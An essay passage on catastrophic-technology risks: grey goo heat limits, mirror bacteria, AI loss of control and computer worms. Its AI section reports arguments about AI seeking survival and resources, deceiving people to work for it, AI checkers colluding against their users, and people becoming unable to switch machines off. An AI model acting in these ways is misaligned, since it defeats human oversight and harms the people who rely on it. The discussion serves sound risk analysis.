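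Freitas calculated how long the last doubling must take if the surface is to stay below a given temperature. If E is the heat released in that doubling and T is the surface temperature in kelvins, the time in seconds is

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates at temperature T, and the second is the heat arriving from the Sun. The answer also depends on how efficient the machines are. Freitas thought 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram of product was realistic, and mentioned 0.1 megajoules as a theoretical figure that no known design could reach.

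| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 °C (about 4 °C of warming in his model) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

His main conclusion, drawn from the first row, is that replicators that warmed the Earth by only about 4 °C would need around twenty months to finish, and that faster ones would be hotter and easier to see.

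The twenty-month estimate looks too long, even on Freitas's own figures. His table implies an E of about 5 × 10²³ joules, because it assumes 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But elsewhere in the paper he estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release only 10²³ joules, and he says that only the carbon could become diamond-like machinery. If the last doubling builds half of that carbon machinery, E is about 6 × 10²² joules and the last doubling takes about two months. The earlier doublings that heat also slows would together take about another two months. People would notice 4 °C of warming in four months, but a defence that took a year to build would be too late.

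Heat also does nothing to slow the replicators while they are few. In one of Freitas's examples, it limits them only when they weigh 50 million tonnes, which is 0.001 per cent of all living matter. If one machine and its copies each replicated every 100 seconds, they would reach that weight in under two hours, ignoring the time needed to spread.

### Sea, air and rock

Replicators might also grow somewhere else first and attack the biosphere later. Freitas examined three such cases.

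"Grey plankton" would live on the seabed, where methane and dissolved carbon dioxide hold far more carbon than all living things do. Robert Freitas calculated that they would warm the bottom water detectably once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes, when they had used less than a billionth of that carbon. "Grey lichens" would build themselves from elements common in rock and run on sunlight. Even if they spread perfectly, they would need about 2.6 years to weigh as much as all living things, by which time they would have converted the top centimetre of all the land on Earth.

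The worrying kind is "grey dust", machines that would float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Freitas thought such a design would be very difficult but possible in theory. After 1.85 days the dust would dim the Sun by 1 per cent, the smallest change that instruments of the time could detect. It would block out the Sun completely after 2.0 days, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. More sensitive dust monitors might find the machines much earlier, and the machines' growth would level off once they began to shade one another. Early detection would help only if someone were already watching the air and had a response ready.

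Freitas recommended that governments immediately stop all experiments with self-copying machines that forage for themselves, but still allow computer simulations. He also recommended satellite monitoring of the whole surface of the Earth for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme to develop defences, including machines that hunt the replicators. Joy called such a defensive shield "outlandishly dangerous", according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

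Transhumanists were the first to read and criticize the paper. On the Extropians' mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but said he had several concerns. Another message in the thread, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that even if every detail in the paper was right, it did not show a safe path to nanotechnology, because people would first have to survive better fighter aircraft and mass-produced nuclear weapons, which would come before armies of replicators.

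### Starting everywhere at once

Kurzweil (2006) described a debate with Freitas about defences. He agreed that ordinary grey goo would be manageable, since its edge would advance slowly and people would see it coming, but he worried about an attack in two stages. In the first stage, the replicators would spread thinly over the whole world, multiplying only until they had used one in a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) of the carbon atoms in the biosphere. In the second, they would all start multiplying where they were at some signal, and Kurzweil thought they would then need about 90 minutes to destroy the biosphere.

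His numbers are consistent with Freitas's. By Freitas's estimate of the carbon in living things, the first stage uses about one kilogram of carbon. If the machines are mostly carbon and as small as Freitas's smallest design, a kilogram is enough to put more than a thousand of them on every square metre of the Earth. They must double about fifty times to multiply by a factor of 10¹⁵, which takes 83 minutes at 100 seconds per doubling.

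The first stage would be extremely hard to detect. One kilogram of replicators, spread over the whole planet and copying themselves every 100 seconds, would give off about a megawatt of heat, which no satellite could detect. Only direct searches of soil, water and living tissue might find them.

The second stage is less plausible as Kurzweil tells it, because the replicators would generate too much heat. Freitas estimated that consuming the biosphere all at once would raise the temperature of the machines and the material they consumed by about 5,000 °C. At realistic efficiencies, forests would catch fire long before the replicators had finished consuming them. Waste heat therefore limits how fast machines can convert living things into replicators, but not by much how fast they can kill them. It would offer little protection against someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere, since the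 fires would destroy it too.

Freitas had considered a similar attack in 2000, under the name "Build/Destroy". The machines multiply in secret, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. He thought defenders would have several advantages during the first stage. They could prepare large numbers of machines in advance and have them concentrate on fighting, while the attackers also had to copy themselves and hide. Breaking a complicated machine also takes fewer resources than building one. Once the destruction starts, advance preparation is the only one of these advantages that still fully applies. The two men therefore disagreed less than it might seem. Freitas's reassuring timetable applies to replicators that grow steadily and detectably, and neither man thought that a defence designed after a two-stage attack had begun would be ready in time.

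### Accident and misuse

In 1986 Drexler warned that an accident could produce grey goo. By 2004 he, Freitas, Kurzweil and Bostrom all considered an accident a smaller danger than deliberate misuse, for good engineering reasons.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research group, listed what a grey goo machine would need, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the list. The machine must be microscopic, able to move about, and protected by a shell that keeps out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals. It must also carry a full set of plans and a computer to read them, break down whatever it finds into simple ingredients, and build copies of itself from them. A factory needs only the ability to build copies of itself and some of the control, and it can get its ingredients from a supplier. Nobody trying to build a factory would add the other abilities by mistake.

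Drexler's early designs used swarms of tiny self-copying machines. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, the group's director of research, replaced them with nanofactories, in which molecular machines stay fixed inside a larger device and pass parts along as in an ordinary factory. A nanofactory can make another nanofactory, so production can still grow exponentially. But a nanofactory cannot move about, live off natural materials or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that self-copying machines in the wild would take great effort to build and bring their builders little benefit. They still recommended banning such machines, but considered weapons a more serious problem because they would be easier to build and states would pay for them.

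The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology overstated the case when it concluded that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of an accidental grey goo. Freitas allowed for one kind of accident, in which experimenters deliberately let artificial organisms evolve and then lose control of them. Kurzweil pointed out that a system without self-copying machines still has self-replication hidden inside it, and that a determined person could get around the safeguards. But he agreed that accidents were not the main danger, and said that grey goo, like an atomic bomb, would not be built by accident.

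Someone who wanted grey goo could still work through the list of requirements, but the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial use for it and little use for terrorists, who have simpler ways to kill people. The Center thought blackmail more likely, and also worried about irresponsible hobbyists. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares these hobbyists to "script kiddies", people who release computer viruses that they could not have written themselves. The comparison is reasonable only if somebody has already published a working design and assemblers are widely available, since a hobbyist would need both.

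Bostrom therefore has good reason to rank misuse as a greater risk than accident. That doesn't mean misuse is likely, because almost anyone able to build grey goo could build something more useful to them.

### Why Drexler regretted the name

Drexler told *Nature* in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The same month, he complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted from serious issues, including strategic competition.

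Drexler (2006) gave a fuller account two years later in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book. He says that researchers in other fields found they attracted more interest when they called their work on particles and coatings "nanotechnology". The public then expected both miracles and man-eating "nanobots" from them. In his account, the researchers could deliver neither, so they declared all of his ideas nonsense. He also says that the organisers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the large American research programme, took care not to invite any speakers or spend any money on molecular manufacturing, and that the subject was taboo in the United States for a decade.

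Drexler is not a neutral source on his own exclusion. He blamed a misreading of his book, and *Engines of Creation* does say that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials and be harmless outside the laboratory. But the book also describes the laboratory accident and the biosphere turning to dust, and it is not surprising that people remembered those. He does seem right that the argument over grey goo got mixed up with the separate question of whether molecular manufacturing could work at all.

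### The dispute over feasibility

The journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, collected early doubts from chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Robert Silby objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid mechanical parts, whereas real molecules bend and vibrate. Rick Danheiser said that some structures in Drexler's drawings could not exist, although he liked the attention Drexler brought to chemistry. Garfinkel himself argued that a lone atom sticks to almost anything it touches, so a robot arm could pick one up easily but would need a great deal of energy to release it. Proteins do carry groups of atoms, but each protein can handle only one or two kinds. He also doubted that an assembler could see what it was doing, because light with a wavelength short enough to show atoms would break the machine apart.

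Drexler replied that assemblers would normally handle reactive groups of atoms rather than single atoms. They would hold these groups in position to within a tenth of a nanometre, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the object being built. He admitted that his language had sometimes suggested that assemblers would handle single atoms. His *Nanosystems* (1992) sets out technically detailed designs for molecular machines. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson thought that little in that book was likely to be very wrong, though he was more critical of what Drexler wrote outside physical science.

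The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry. In 2001 he raised what he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and there is no room for enough tiny fingers to control them all. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they moved, which is close to Garfinkel's point.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that they could not be necessary because enzymes and ribosomes put molecules together without them. Smalley responded to this comparison in an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. He argued that assemblers that worked like enzymes would need water, and then could not make most of the materials Drexler had promised, such as silicon and steel. He also asked what chemistry they would use if they did not work like enzymes.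 Drexler said that they would hold molecules mechanically and press them together, with no liquid. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the desired way.

Drexler thought the exchange showed that Smalley had refuted only the popular version of his ideas, which is half right. Smalley's objections seriously weaken the case for a universal assembler, which could build nearly anything, but they don't rule out a machine with a few well-chosen tools that makes a limited range of products. Grey goo would need more than a few tools, because a replicator in the wild would have to take apart wood, leaves, insects and bacteria, and sort thousands of different molecules, before it could start to build. So a nanofactory fed with pure chemicals could be feasible even if grey goo is not.

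In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, examined *Nanosystems*. Its report, as quoted by Drexler, said that the speed, error rates and efficiency of the machines described there could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. Drexler welcomed this as an informed judgement at last, though it left open whether the machines would work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a foundation considering whether to fund work on these risks, likewise found little agreement about whether atomically precise manufacturing, the newer name for Drexler's idea, was feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when.

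As of 2026, there is still no nanofactory, let alone a replicator that could feed itself outdoors, but the methods that might lead to them have improved a great deal. In 2006 Drexler hoped to combine frameworks of folded DNA with designed proteins. Researchers can now design proteins with AI in hours, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for protein design. Other groups use the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to position phosphorus atoms in silicon for quantum computers. This is atomically precise construction, but it is slow, works on a flat surface and requires a large laboratory. In 2003 Bostrom reported enthusiasts' guess that the first assembler would be built by 2028 at the latest, which will probably be wrong.

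Transhumanists still count grey goo among the threats to humanity. Honigmann notes in a review that Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) lists it with nuclear war, new biological dangers and runaway AI.

### Mirror bacteria

A more immediate case came from biology in December 2024, when the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published a warning in *Science* about "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution has never produced one, and nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA.

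Living things recognise their enemies and their food largely by molecular shape. Much of an animal's immune system might therefore fail to detect a mirror bacterium, as might the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Adamala and her colleagues concluded that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread through the environment with little to stop them. They thought that making such a bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments. They wrote that nobody should try to make one, or fund the attempt, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them, including Adamala, had earlier hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

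This is close to what Drexler imagined in 1986: a replicator that escapes the checks on natural organisms because its chemistry is different. The case is stronger than his in one way, because a grey goo machine needs five difficult abilities that no engineer has yet combined, while an ordinary bacterium already has all five and a mirror copy might keep most of them. The reassuring argument about accidents therefore doesn't apply to mirror bacteria. If a laboratory made a hardy one for harmless reasons, such as producing drugs that the body breaks down slowly, it might be able to live outside the laboratory.

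Mirror bacteria would differ from grey goo in speed and scale. They would be no tougher or more efficient than other bacteria, and they could not eat everything. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong molecular shape for them, so they would probably grow slowly in many places. They would do harm mainly by infecting living things, whereas grey goo would turn living things into copies of itself. Freitas's calculations about heat are of little help here, because a slow infection would not warm the planet. The evidence is also indirect, because scientists can test how immune cells respond to separate mirror-image molecules, but they cannot test a whole mirror bacterium without creating one, which they want to avoid.

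In 2025 scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risk from mirror cells, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which research to restrict, since mirror-image molecules that cannot copy themselves are useful in medicine and do not carry the same danger. The moratorium Freitas proposed in 2000 would not have covered any of this work, because it applied only to machines. He thought existing rules on genetic engineering already covered living things.

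## Artificial intelligence and robots beyond human control

Unlike grey goo, which would need no intelligence, the machines in warnings about AI could plan, invent and trade better than people do, though they might never copy themselves. Transhumanists and the writers they drew on gave four reasons why people might lose control of such machines. The machines might improve themselves too fast for anyone to keep up, pursue a goal that nobody intended, outbid people for the resources that human life depends on, or become so useful that people would depend on them too much to switch them off.

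None of these arguments needs a machine that hates people, and only one needs a machine that seeks power.

| Argument | Must the machine seek power? | How capable must it be? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion | No | Better than people at designing AI |
| Wrong goal | Yes, as a means to its goal | Able to overpower or outwit people |
| Displacement by competition | No, it only has to compete | Cheaper than people at nearly all work |
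| Gradual dependence | No | Better than people at particular decisions |

The intelligence explosion argument is only about how fast AI could improve. It is grounds for expecting disaster only if there is another reason to expect harm, such as an AI with the wrong goal. But improvement that fast would leave people very little time to correct the goal.

### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, gave the argument its usual form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has three premises:

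1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, and the improvements would not soon run out.

Therefore machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good was optimistic at first. He opened his paper, as Gizmodo recounts, by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the argument often leave out this condition, although most of the later dispute is about whether anyone can meet it. In a private 1998 note, which the writer James Barrat later published, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

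Drexler reached a similar conclusion in *Engines of Creation* from an engineering argument. He distinguished technical AI, which designs things, from social AI, which deals with people, and thought that technical AI alone would transform research. Electronics built by assemblers might run a design program a million times faster than an engineer thinks, completing a year of thought in 32 seconds.

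In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the arrival of human beings. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out actions in their heads first. Vinge argued that machines that ran such trials even faster would leave us as far behind as we left the animals. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

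Good's third premise is the doubtful one. A better designer works faster, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Suppose the first machine takes a time T to design its successor, each generation works s times as fast as the last, and each new design is d times as hard. If d is smaller than s, the total time for all the generations is

T × (1 + d/s + (d/s)² + …) = T / (1 − d/s).

If T is two years, s is 2 and d is 1.5, infinitely many generations would take eight years in total. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but progress would get faster until it reached them. If d is 2.5 instead, each generation takes a quarter longer than the one before, and there is no explosion. Good gave a reason to think that s is greater than 1, but none to think that d is smaller than s.

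Some research work may not speed up. If a tenth of research time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only ten times faster. Defenders of the argument can reply that a cleverer researcher needs fewer experiments, and that a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into one.

Vinge described how the runaway might fail to happen. A minority of experts at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the brain had up to ten billion times the computing power of the computers of the time. In that scenario, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Speed gains in single processors did slow around 2005, but total computing power kept growing because engineers used more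 processors at once.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagreed about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations, which firms copy and buy from one another, so no project gets far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to improve its own methods of improvement would be unlike any firm in history. In late 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, as Hanson would expect, but this is weak evidence about what would happen once AI systems can do AI research without people.

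### A machine with the wrong goal

The wrong-goal argument starts from the premise that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal. More computers, more materials and freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any of them. People use the same materials and might interfere, so a sufficiently powerful machine would push them aside unless its goal gave them enough weight. Bostrom's example was a machine that turned the solar system into a calculator, and he said explicitly that he was assuming its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do this.

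Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could use people's atoms for this without hating them. He asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the danger, which steps of the argument he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", so the premise about goals is less controversial than the conclusion.

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence soon and was fairly calm about this danger, though much later he called for a worldwide halt. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called Bostrom's kind of case the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", after a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He described two ways it could happen. A machine meant to help people might not predict far enough ahead to detect that its method would kill them. Or its programmers might make the proof its ultimate goal and leave out everything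 that made them want a proof, including that people would be alive to read it.

He thought the second mistake would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". As a simple precaution against the first, he suggested that the machine estimate how many grams of matter an action will affect and consider the consequences more carefully when the number is large. He also argued that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice that doing so was unfriendly, and that many smaller mistakes would show up in the laboratory first.

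In the same work, Yudkowsky described "convergent subgoals", steps that help with almost any goal, such as becoming more effective and surviving. Using all the matter in the solar system might improve a machine's results only very slightly, but that would be reason enough to do it if nothing in its goals favoured leaving things as they are. Yudkowsky did not think that this made safe AI impossible, because a machine has no reason to pursue a subgoal that defeats the goal it serves. A machine that cared about people, for example, would not take them apart to help them. Some goals can also be permanently completed, after which the machine has no reason to go on existing.

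Five years later, Yudkowsky (2006) was more worried about the programmers. In a draft chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's book on global risks, he argued that researchers might assemble a working intelligence piece by piece without understanding it, and then believe it was friendly on no better grounds than an alchemist had for expecting gold. By contrast, an engineer who promises that a bridge will carry 30 tons has chosen a design simple enough to justify the promise. This part of the chapter has held up well. Good had expected that designers would first need to understand more about the brain or about thought, but engineers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of data and only partly understand how the resulting systems work.

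Yudkowsky attributed some of the overconfidence to our habit of imagining other minds as human. The psychologists Barrett and Keil gave people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. Readers still pictured Uncomp as being much like a person, though less so than other readers pictured God.

### Would it not know what we meant?

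Many people find it absurd that a superintelligence would misread a simple request so badly. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that writers who call such a mistake consistent with superintelligence are using a strange definition of "intelligence".

Yudkowsky had already argued this point with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested that machines could learn to recognise human happiness and make it their goal. Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a powerful machine might fill space with such pictures. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky should not assume a version of his idea too poor to make distinctions that any person finds trivial.

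In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky replied with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it learned to sort them perfectly. It then failed the army's own tests because it had learned to recognise the weather. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Yudkowsky never found the story's origin, and it may be a legend, but researchers have since documented many real failures of this kind.

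In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. He was right about that, but the difficulty remains for any machine that learns its goal from examples, because a limited set of examples always fits more than one goal.

Current AI shows that Hibbard and Loosemore were right about part of this dispute. Language models can correctly infer that someone who asks for a proof does not want to die for it, so a crude misreading of instructions is no longer the most likely cause of disaster. But a model may describe its makers' intentions accurately and still act in whatever way its training happened to reward.

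### Machines that check machines

Drexler's early answer to untrustworthy AI was to have several AI systems check one another, so people would not have to trust any single machine or follow every detail of its work. According to Vinge, Drexler expected rules or physical confinement to let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely.

Using several AI systems to check designs for danger can be very effective if the systems fail independently. If five checkers each miss one dangerous design in ten, all five miss only one in 100,000. But if they share a blind spot that covers one dangerous design in a hundred, adding checkers cannot reduce the misses below one in a hundred. Protection depends on differences between the systems, and today's leading models are not very different, since companies train them by similar methods on much of the same text. Capable systems might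 also cooperate with one another against the people relying on them.

Vinge also objected that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. The same objection applies to checking if the checks are slow or expensive. It applies less where the checks also catch ordinary mistakes, because customers will pay for a machine that makes fewer of them.

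### Displacement by competition

Moravec's comparison with the South American marsupials assumes that robots will do nearly all work more cheaply than people, that robot industries will compete freely for matter, energy and space, and that people will not own enough to pay the resulting prices. Under these assumptions, people would starve even if every robot were honest and obeyed the law. The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion or a mistaken goal.

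If a robot can do a person's yearly work for $1,000 in energy and repairs, no employer will pay a person much more than that to do it. If competition for land and energy has also raised the cost of food and shelter to $3,000 a year, a worker cannot live on those wages. This can happen even though, as economists often point out, two parties can gain from trade when one is better at everything. The possibility of such gains guarantees only that people would have something to sell, not that they would earn enough to live on.

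Moravec's premise about ownership is his weakest. People who held land or shares in robot companies would grow richer as prices rose. The outcome he describes would therefore most threaten people who live on their wages, unless property also passes from people to machines.

His natural history is doubtful. Palaeontologists now think that the large pouched predators of South America had mostly died out before big cats arrived from the north. Opossums, which are marsupials, have spread north as far as Canada. Superior competitors sometimes drive out other species, but his example does not show that they almost always do.

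Moravec proposed law and taxation as restraints. In passages that Joy quotes, Moravec expected humanity's main job in this century to be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries", partly through laws requiring them to be "nice". He also warned how dangerous people could become if they turned themselves into superintelligent robots. Bostrom pointed out that competition between societies would weaken such restraints.

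A government also has to want to protect its people. Rulers have always needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given ordinary people some power even under bad governments. Machines could remove that need. Vinge recalls that Drexler, discussing nanotechnology, said governments might decide they no longer need citizens. Taxes on robots could support everyone in comfort, as Moravec said, but only as long as people who cared about everyone else controlled the government.

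Vinge thought extinction might not be the worst outcome. He pointed to the many ways we treat animals, and imagined minds with human-level ability working as components of larger machines. Good had proposed a rule for such a world, which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge liked the rule but admitted it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

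### Robots have lagged behind

To displace people, machines would have to farm, mine, build and repair. Joy treated computing power as the main obstacle to building such machines, but Moravec had already identified perception and movement as a harder problem in *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the abilities of a one-year-old in these two areas.

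He was right. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but no robot can go into an unfamiliar house and reliably do the chores. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had some 4.7 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these repeat a narrow set of movements in a place that engineers have arranged for them. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, on roads their operators have prepared for. Makers of humanoid robots sold thousands of them in 2025. The company 1X began taking orders that year for NEO, a household robot, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned.

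The gap exists partly because language models could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, while nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands feel and do.

For now, AI's dependence on human workers gives people some protection, since a machine that got rid of them would lose the miners, electricians and chip-factory workers who keep it running. This protection is weaker than it looks, because an AI could get people to work for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. It could also do harm without a body, for instance by breaking into computers.

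### Gradual dependence

The passage by Kaczynski that troubled Joy describes people losing control without any robots, rebellion or explosion. Kaczynski expressly denied that people would choose to hand over power or that machines would seize it. He argued as follows:

1. Machines will make some decisions better than people do.
2. People will therefore hand over those decisions, one at a time and for good reasons.
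3. The systems that result will become too complicated for people to run.
4. By then, switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

Therefore the machines will be in control, whatever they want and even if they want nothing.

People will switch a system off only when they expect to lose more by leaving it on than by doing without it. The more they rely on the system, the more they would lose without it, and the more harm they will tolerate from it. If they relied on it completely, they would tolerate almost any harm.

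Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. A small elite would then command the large machines and would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, and a more humane one might persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. A kind one might look after them like domestic animals, giving them hobbies to keep them busy and treating anyone who was dissatisfied. Safer machines would not prevent these outcomes, which would result mainly from a failure to control the machines' owners.

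When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgement he trusted, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines. His reply would fail as an answer to Kaczynski, because getting used to each small change is how people would become dependent.

A better objection is that we already depend on machines that do not control us. A modern city would soon be in serious trouble without electricity, but engineers understand the power grid and can replace it piece by piece. People could likewise depend on AI in general while remaining free to replace any particular system with a competitor's. This answers Kaczynski as long as the competing systems do not share the same faults and somebody can still tell good decisions from bad ones, but his third premise is that nobody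 will be able to tell.

That premise does not yet hold for programming. Many people now rely on AI to write code, but most of them wrote their own a few years ago and could do so again. Going back will be harder once most programmers have never had to write code themselves.

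## Computer viruses and cyberattacks

Self-copying programs were the first wholly artificial replicators to spread beyond their makers' control, decades before anyone could hope to build a molecular assembler. A computer virus attaches copies of itself to other programs and spreads when people run or share them. A worm spreads across a network without anyone's help. Writing either has never required much equipment. In 1982, a fifteen-year-old wrote Elk Cloner, one of the first viruses to spread in the wild, for Apple computers.

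The first large accident came in November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he apparently meant to spread quietly. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris expected that administrators might fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had it install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This was far too often, and copies piled up until machines stopped working. By the usual rough estimate, the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

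Joy and Kurzweil agreed that people had coped with computer viruses, but disagreed about whether people would cope as well with physical replicators. Joy thought runaway copying on a network would at worst disable a machine or take down the network, while the newer technologies carried "a risk of substantial damage in the physical world". Kurzweil replied six months later, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), that the record against viruses was a useful test case and gave "a small measure of comfort".

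### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil repeated the comparison for years and added to it. Put together, his argument runs as follows:

1. Artificial replicators have been loose on computer networks for decades and have become steadily more sophisticated.
2. The knowledge needed to fight them was open, so there were many defenders, with the same tools as the attackers.
3. No regulator held the defenders up, so they answered each new virus within hours or days.
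4. The networks survived, and the damage was small compared with the benefits.
5. Replicators that could kill people would meet a much stronger response.

Therefore, defences can also keep pace with engineered pathogens and nanomachines, as long as people continue the research those defences depend on.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The fourth is broadly true, although Kurzweil's figures for it are imprecise. In 2000 he put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks, which makes the benefit more than a thousand times the damage. In a later lecture he said the benefit was hundreds of times the damage. He gave no calculation for either figure, but the benefit is so large that the difference hardly matters. The other three premises concern points on which software and living things differ.

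### Who gains from open knowledge

In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), Kurzweil argued that restricting knowledge about viruses would have slowed defenders and probably shifted the balance towards attackers. This is plausible for software, because when a researcher reports a flaw, the maker can write a repair once and send it to every user.

Kurzweil did not apply the same rule to biology. In October 2005 he and Joy argued together in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Bill Hibbard noted the conflict in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, remarking that the two men preferred secretive government programmes for viruses. Their position was reasonable, because someone able to build the virus could use the genome at once, whereas a vaccine needs months of testing and manufacture. But this implies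 that openness favours defenders only where they can act on new knowledge faster than attackers, so Kurzweil's second premise depends on his third.

Computers also have many defenders partly because hundreds of millions of people happened to own machines that caught viruses, and companies could make money by protecting them. But hardly anyone will pay for protection against a pathogen or a nanomachine that does not exist yet.

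### How fast defenders can respond

A computer worm can spread too fast for a response that takes hours. The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, it would have spread from one machine to all of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable ones in a little over sixteen doublings, or about two and a third minutes. Slammer actually took ten minutes to reach 90 per cent of them, because its own traffic clogged the network. It carried no instructions to destroy anything, but much of South Korea lost its internet connection for hours, and an emergency call centre near Seattle had to work on paper.

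Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, also exploited a flaw that Microsoft had repaired two months before. A new defence therefore ends the period of vulnerability only once enough people are using it. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time attackers took to exploit a new flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023.

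Still, computers have advantages in a crisis that bodies and ecosystems lack.

| Task | Computers | Human bodies | Ecosystems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designing a remedy | Often hours or days | Sometimes days for a vaccine, then months of trials | Often nobody knows of one |
| Delivering it | Over the network | One person at a time | Usually impossible over large areas |
| Undoing the damage | Reinstall from a clean copy | Partial at best, and impossible after death | Rare, and impossible after extinction |

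In 2017 NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers around the world, including almost every server that kept the directory of its network. One server in Ghana escaped because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy and reinstalled 45,000 computers in about ten days. A population of animals can't be restored from a clean copy in this way. A fungus that people have carried around the world has contributed to the probable extinction of about 90 amphibian species, and nobody knows how to remove it from the wild.

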